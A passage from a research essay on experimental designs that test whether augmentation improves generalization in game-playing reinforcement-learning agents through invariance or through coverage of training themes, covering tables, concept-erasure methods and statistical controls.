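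Some outcomes would count against coverage. In the toy game, 100 levels already contain nearly all 20 themes. If repainting levels in those same themes still helped at 500 levels but not with unlimited levels, a shortage of themes couldn't explain the gain, though a shortage of theme-layout combinations could. No outcome would count strongly against invariance, because an agent can learn the same invariance from added levels as from augmentation.

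Researchers have filled in parts of this grid. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of levels and the network together, and Wang and colleagues tested mixreg at several level counts and network sizes. In image classification, Geiping and colleagues found that wider networks gained more from augmentation, measured by how many extra images would give the same improvement. Wider networks may have had more overfitting to correct or made better use of the augmented images.

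### Counting layouts and themes separately

Adding seeds increases the number of layouts and themes together. An experimenter who controls the two separately can train on 100 or 1,000 layouts and on 10 or 20 themes, assigning themes to layouts at random. The table gives the predicted test returns in the toy game for the lookup agent, which learns a separate rule for each theme, and for the theme-blind agent.

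| Training set | Lookup agent, all 20 themes | Lookup agent, 21st theme | Theme-blind agent, any theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layouts, 10 themes | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 layouts, 10 themes | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 layouts, 20 themes | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Extra layouts don't help either agent here because one level is enough to learn a theme. A real agent also has to learn about layouts, so its return would probably rise with layout count under both explanations. The useful comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar themes at the same layout count.

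The test themes should vary in their distance from the nearest training theme, counting any themes produced by augmentation as training themes. Return should fall with distance if the gains come from coverage and stay level if they come from invariance. A sharp fall just outside the training themes would be evidence against invariance, while a high return on themes unlike any in training would be evidence against coverage.

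Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with simulated robots in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the robots in front of four still backgrounds and tested them in front of moving videos. Their method, DARL, adds a classifier that learns to identify the background from the network's representation, and trains the representation to make the classifier fail.

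In a task where a cheetah-like robot runs, the return of an agent trained with random crops alone fell by 74.1% in its most distant test environment, while DARL's fell by 23.5%. Both agents trained on the same four backgrounds, so the range of backgrounds in training can't explain the difference. This favours invariance, although DARL was clearly not fully invariant. The evidence is also limited because there were only three runs. Li and colleagues measured distance within each agent's own representation, so the most distant environment may have been different for the two agents. A distance calculated from the images and fixed before training would allow a fairer comparison.

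Counting layouts or tasks can also overstate diversity when some contain others. In Banyan, a six-step recipe contains simpler recipes that are themselves training tasks, so Seth and colleagues count 6*n* nested tasks as a diversity of only *n*.

### Showing the same state in different themes

An experimenter can also pause the game, change only the theme, and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. The layout, object positions and the agent's network stay the same. Some replacement themes should come from training and others should be new.

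Suppose each level of the toy game requires one choice between two actions, and the lookup agent has trained on 10 of the 20 themes. It chooses correctly in those themes and wrongly in the rest. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its choices in two themes, on the scale from 0 to 0.69 used for the Procgen background swaps.

| Themes compared | Lookup agent | Theme-blind agent |
|---|---|---|
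| Two training themes | 0 | 0 |
| A training theme and a new theme | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two new themes | 0 | 0 |

Only the comparison between a training theme and a new one separates the agents. The lookup agent looks invariant across two new themes because it makes the same mistake in both. Averaging over all 19 possible replacements for a training theme could also hide the pattern, because the lookup agent's average divergence would be 0.36, which an agent moderately sensitive to every theme could also produce.

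If a method works through invariance, it should reduce the divergence and raise return on new themes. A higher return with no fall in divergence would count against invariance. If the method works through coverage, the divergence should fall only on themes that the method added to training, or on similar ones, so an equal fall on very different themes would count against coverage.

The experimenter should also change something that matters, such as an enemy's position, and check that the agent responds differently. Ko and Ok point out that an agent could satisfy DrAC's penalty perfectly by responding to every image in the same way.

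The background swaps by Raileanu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues covered much of this design. Ko and Ok added a comparison over time. In Heist, they trained an agent for 20 million steps before adding random crops. Its responses to the original and cropped images then became more alike, and its return on new levels rose quickly. In Chaser, another agent received crops only for its first 5 million steps, and its responses moved apart again after the crops stopped. Following one agent before and after the change avoids many of the differences between separately trained agents. But Ko and Ok measured sensitivity to the same alteration they used in training, so this isn't a test on unseen values.

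### Using a sham augmentation

Augmentation adds both new images and noise to training. To control for the noise, a sham augmentation disturbs training as much as the real one, but in a way unrelated to how the test levels differ from the training levels. If they differ only in theme, recolouring is the real augmentation and shifting the image could be the sham. The experimenter could match their strengths by measuring how much each changes the actions of an agent trained without augmentation.

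If the sham helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from noise or some other general effect on training. If it doesn't help, either explanation could still be right. To separate them, the experimenter needs two equally strong kinds of recolouring, one that includes the colours of the test themes and one that avoids them. Only the first should help if the benefit comes from coverage, but both should help if it comes from invariance.

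In the toy game, repainting levels in themes from the test's list greatly raised the lookup agent's test return. Adding copies in themes outside that list would not change the agent's test return.

Ko and Ok's results come close to a sham comparison. The table shows the return for each alteration they used in DrAC's penalty, with plain PPO's return set to 1.

| Alteration | Training levels | Same levels, new backgrounds | New levels |
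|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Colour jitter | 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Random crop | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.52 |

In Ko and Ok's experiments, changing colours helped only with new backgrounds, and cropping helped only with new levels. If the benefits came mainly from noise, each augmentation should have helped somewhat on both tests. However, the colour results average over seven games and the crop results over six, with only Heist and Maze in common, and Ko and Ok didn't match the strengths of the augmentations. In image classification, unrelated augmentations did help, so this pattern may not hold everywhere.

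Maze can serve as another kind of control, because an agent there gains little by ignoring scenery. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that methods based on invariance fail in Maze for this reason. They trained one policy to explore and several others to seek reward, and used the exploring policy when the others disagreed. With 200 training levels, their agents solved 83% of unseen mazes. A method that raises return in Maze may therefore be improving exploration rather than invariance or coverage.

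### Comparing with built-in invariance

The easiest way to build in invariance to themes is to replace every background with plain black before the image reaches the network. The experimenter then trains four groups of agents on the same levels, one with black backgrounds only, one with augmentation only, one with both, and one with neither.

If recolouring helps only by making agents ignore backgrounds, it should add nothing once every background is black. Any remaining gain must come from something else, such as noise or less reliance on the colours of other objects. This comparison alone can't distinguish invariance from coverage, because coverage also predicts no gain when the agent never sees a background. Separating them requires comparing the augmented agent with the agent that has built-in invariance, on backgrounds outside the augmentation's range. Coverage is the better explanation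 if the augmented agent falls behind only on those backgrounds, and invariance is better if it keeps up everywhere.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, made a similar comparison with image classifiers. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, each with copies rotated into four orientations. One network also had rotation invariance built in through shared weights, another had a penalty for changing its outputs when an image turned, and the third had only the rotated copies. They also scored how consistently each network relied on the same parts of a digit after rotation, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

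| Network | Accuracy | Change in raw outputs | Agreement on important parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated copies only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotated copies and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained only on rotated copies was almost as accurate as the invariant one, but it apparently used different features for different orientations, much like a lookup agent. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing but kept the same rotations as in training, this network's invariance deteriorated quickly, a weakness that a test on familiar images would not have revealed.

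The pooled network from Trumpp and colleagues is a partial example of this design in reinforcement learning, though some of its advantage may come from having fewer parameters.

### Removing level information from a trained agent

Garcin and colleagues could read level information from an agent's representation, but that doesn't show that the policy used it. A more direct test is to freeze the network, remove this information from the representation just before the layer that outputs actions, and measure return on familiar and unseen levels.

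If the experimenter removes theme information from the toy game, the theme-blind agent still wins every time, but the lookup agent can no longer tell which rule to apply and starts losing even in themes it had learned. Coverage therefore predicts lower return on familiar themes, while invariance predicts no change. If return on unseen levels rises, the agent's reliance on the theme was probably hurting its performance there.

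*LEACE* (2023) describes a standard method for removing information about a label from a model's representations. The method makes the average representation the same for every label, so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. It does this with the smallest possible change to the representations, measured by average squared distance.

If the labels are 200 levels, removing every direction in which their averages differ could discard most of what the policy uses. The averages can differ in up to 199 directions, and the final shared layer of the usual Procgen network has only 256 units, so as few as 57 dimensions could remain. Some of the lost information would be useful, because levels also differ in their walls and enemies. Theme is a safer target than level identity, because 20 themes give at most 19 directions to remove.

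Linear removal can also leave too much behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label, and that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the method but not necessarily for new data. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when a linear layer chooses among more than two options, its predictions can still reveal the removed label. This could happen in Procgen, where agents usually choose among 15 actions with a single linear layer.

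Newer methods address some of these problems. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a representation independent of the label, and a decoder that can put a chosen label back. In a game, an experimenter could use this to swap one theme for another inside the network. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers removing a label separately within each group of inputs that need the same answer. For an agent, each group could be the states where a strong reference agent chooses the same action. Removing information about the level would then be less likely to remove the information the agent uses to decide when to jump.

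A fall in return doesn't prove that the agent was using the removed information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that if a network encodes a concept nonlinearly, a linear method may have to remove directions that also carry unrelated information. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the falls in return. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) cites evidence that this control can hide a real effect when the removed part is small and results vary widely between random choices. The control would be more reliable if it matched the amount of variation removed and were repeated many times.

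Researchers have already changed agents' behaviour by editing their representations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a Sokoban agent of the kind that Guez and colleagues had trained. The paper identified a pattern of activity representing that the agent would never step onto a given square, and added it along a short route to steer the agent onto a longer one. As a control, random patterns of similar size were added instead.

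*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits robot policies more gently. It breaks a layer's activity into features, multiplies chosen features by a factor, and adds only the resulting difference to the original activity. An experimenter could use this method to reduce a theme feature gradually and see at what point play breaks down.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) provides useful controls by comparing each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. For a game agent, the wrong target might be another label with 20 values that also doesn't affect the best action.

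Removing information from the representation during training has produced less clear results. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) used separate networks for the policy and the reward prediction. They then added a classifier that guessed which of two observations came earlier in an episode, and trained the policy's representation to confuse it. This addition raised average test return on Procgen only from 162.3 to 163.7, on a scale where plain PPO scores 100. Over ten runs, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8, so the true effect could easily be zero.

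The result doesn't rule out a benefit from removing level information. How far an episode has progressed is only one clue to the level, and the separate policy network may have contained little information about progress to begin with. The removal may also have been incomplete, because, as *LEACE* notes, a newly trained classifier can often recover information that this kind of training was supposed to remove.

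### Controls for all six designs

Going from 200 to 2,000 levels with the same number of steps per level takes ten times as many training steps, so an experiment can't hold both total steps and steps per level constant. The best approach is to run at least one pair of level counts both ways, once with total steps fixed and once with steps per level fixed, and to report visits per level for the other comparisons. Levels with the same number of visits can still differ in steps because, as Tan and colleagues note, settings with longer episodes contribute more data.

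Choosing augmentations by test return exaggerates their benefit. Using a separate set of validation levels to choose them avoids this. Raileanu and colleagues instead selected augmentations by training return, and their method did about as well on unseen levels as using the best augmentation for each game. Choosing augmentations at random raised average test return by only 3.4% over plain PPO.

Most of the designs compare one gain with another, which takes many runs. The estimate that augmentation's benefit on Bigfish declines by 1.1 points, for example, came from only three runs per setting. If that estimate is correct, an experiment would need about eight runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the true decline is half as large, it would need about 30.

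The experiments also need games and level counts that keep scores well above random play and well below the maximum. If the plain agent already wins 98% of test levels, no method can improve its score much, and agents that play at close to a random level may show no effect because their scores are too low. Pilot runs can identify suitable games and level counts.

Experimenters should report gains both in points and as exchange rates, at every level count. Calculating an exchange rate requires a curve of performance against level count for agents trained without the method, preferably extending to far more levels than the main experiment uses. Reporting a single exchange rate can mislead, as Geiping and colleagues found with images. Their strongest mix of distortions was worth the most extra data at its peak, but its value then fell quickly as the dataset grew, while simple flips kept helping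 up to about 350,000 images.

### Interpolation, finite tests and dulled responses

A policy that changes smoothly between training values can easily be mistaken for an invariant one. Suppose a background's colour is a number from 0 to 1, and an agent wins whenever the colour is within 0.1 of one it trained on. If it trains at every tenth from 0 to 1, it wins across the whole range. Leaving out 0.5 makes no difference, because every colour is still within 0.1 of a training value. Leaving out 0.4 and 0.6 as well makes the agent lose everywhere between those two colours. Tests therefore need gaps of several widths, as well as values beyond both ends of the range, because an invariant agent would do equally well on all of them.

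Perin (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied a harder version of this problem, in which some classes of image appeared in training at every rotation and others at only some. A network that had learned a general rule about rotation could have applied it to the incomplete classes, but several standard networks failed to do so on handwritten digits. According to Perin's theory, very wide networks succeed only when the similarity between neighbouring views outweighs the more distant relationships that rotation creates. A game version of the experiment would train an agent on some kinds of layout in every theme and others in only a few, then test it on the missing combinations.

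*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) suggests that a network can carry a learned invariance to new objects. Networks trained to ignore chosen transformations of synthetic objects kept much of this invariance on objects they had not seen, although it transferred less well to random patterns than to images. An experiment should test separately whether a learned invariance extends to new objects and to new transformations.

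No finite test can show that an agent is invariant to every possible theme, but it can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent passes on 20 themes drawn at random from a large collection, up to 14% of the themes in that collection could still make it fail, at 95% confidence. With 100 themes, the bound falls to 3%. These bounds apply only to the collection sampled. Searching for the theme that most changes the agent's actions would also help, because it can find rare failures that random sampling misses.

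An agent can also become less sensitive to themes by becoming less sensitive to everything. In Moskalev and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for responding to rotation made networks less responsive to any small change in the image, which may explain the drop in accuracy from 94.0% to 87.9%. They also analysed a linear network with weights $W$, which trains on the penalty alone for a single image $x$ and its rotated copy $Gx$. After training for time $t$, the weights are

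$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-\Sigma t}, \qquad \Sigma = (x - Gx)(x - Gx)^\top.$$

This reduces the network's response in the direction $x - Gx$ and leaves its response in perpendicular directions unchanged. The mathematics rules out an increase in the network's greatest sensitivity, but it doesn't imply a general loss of sensitivity. Moskalev and colleagues found that loss by measuring trained networks.

The same measurement can be made in a game by comparing how much an agent's actions change when the game's theme changes with how much they change when an enemy moves. If a method reduces both responses by the same proportion, it has made the agent less sensitive overall but no more selective about what it ignores.
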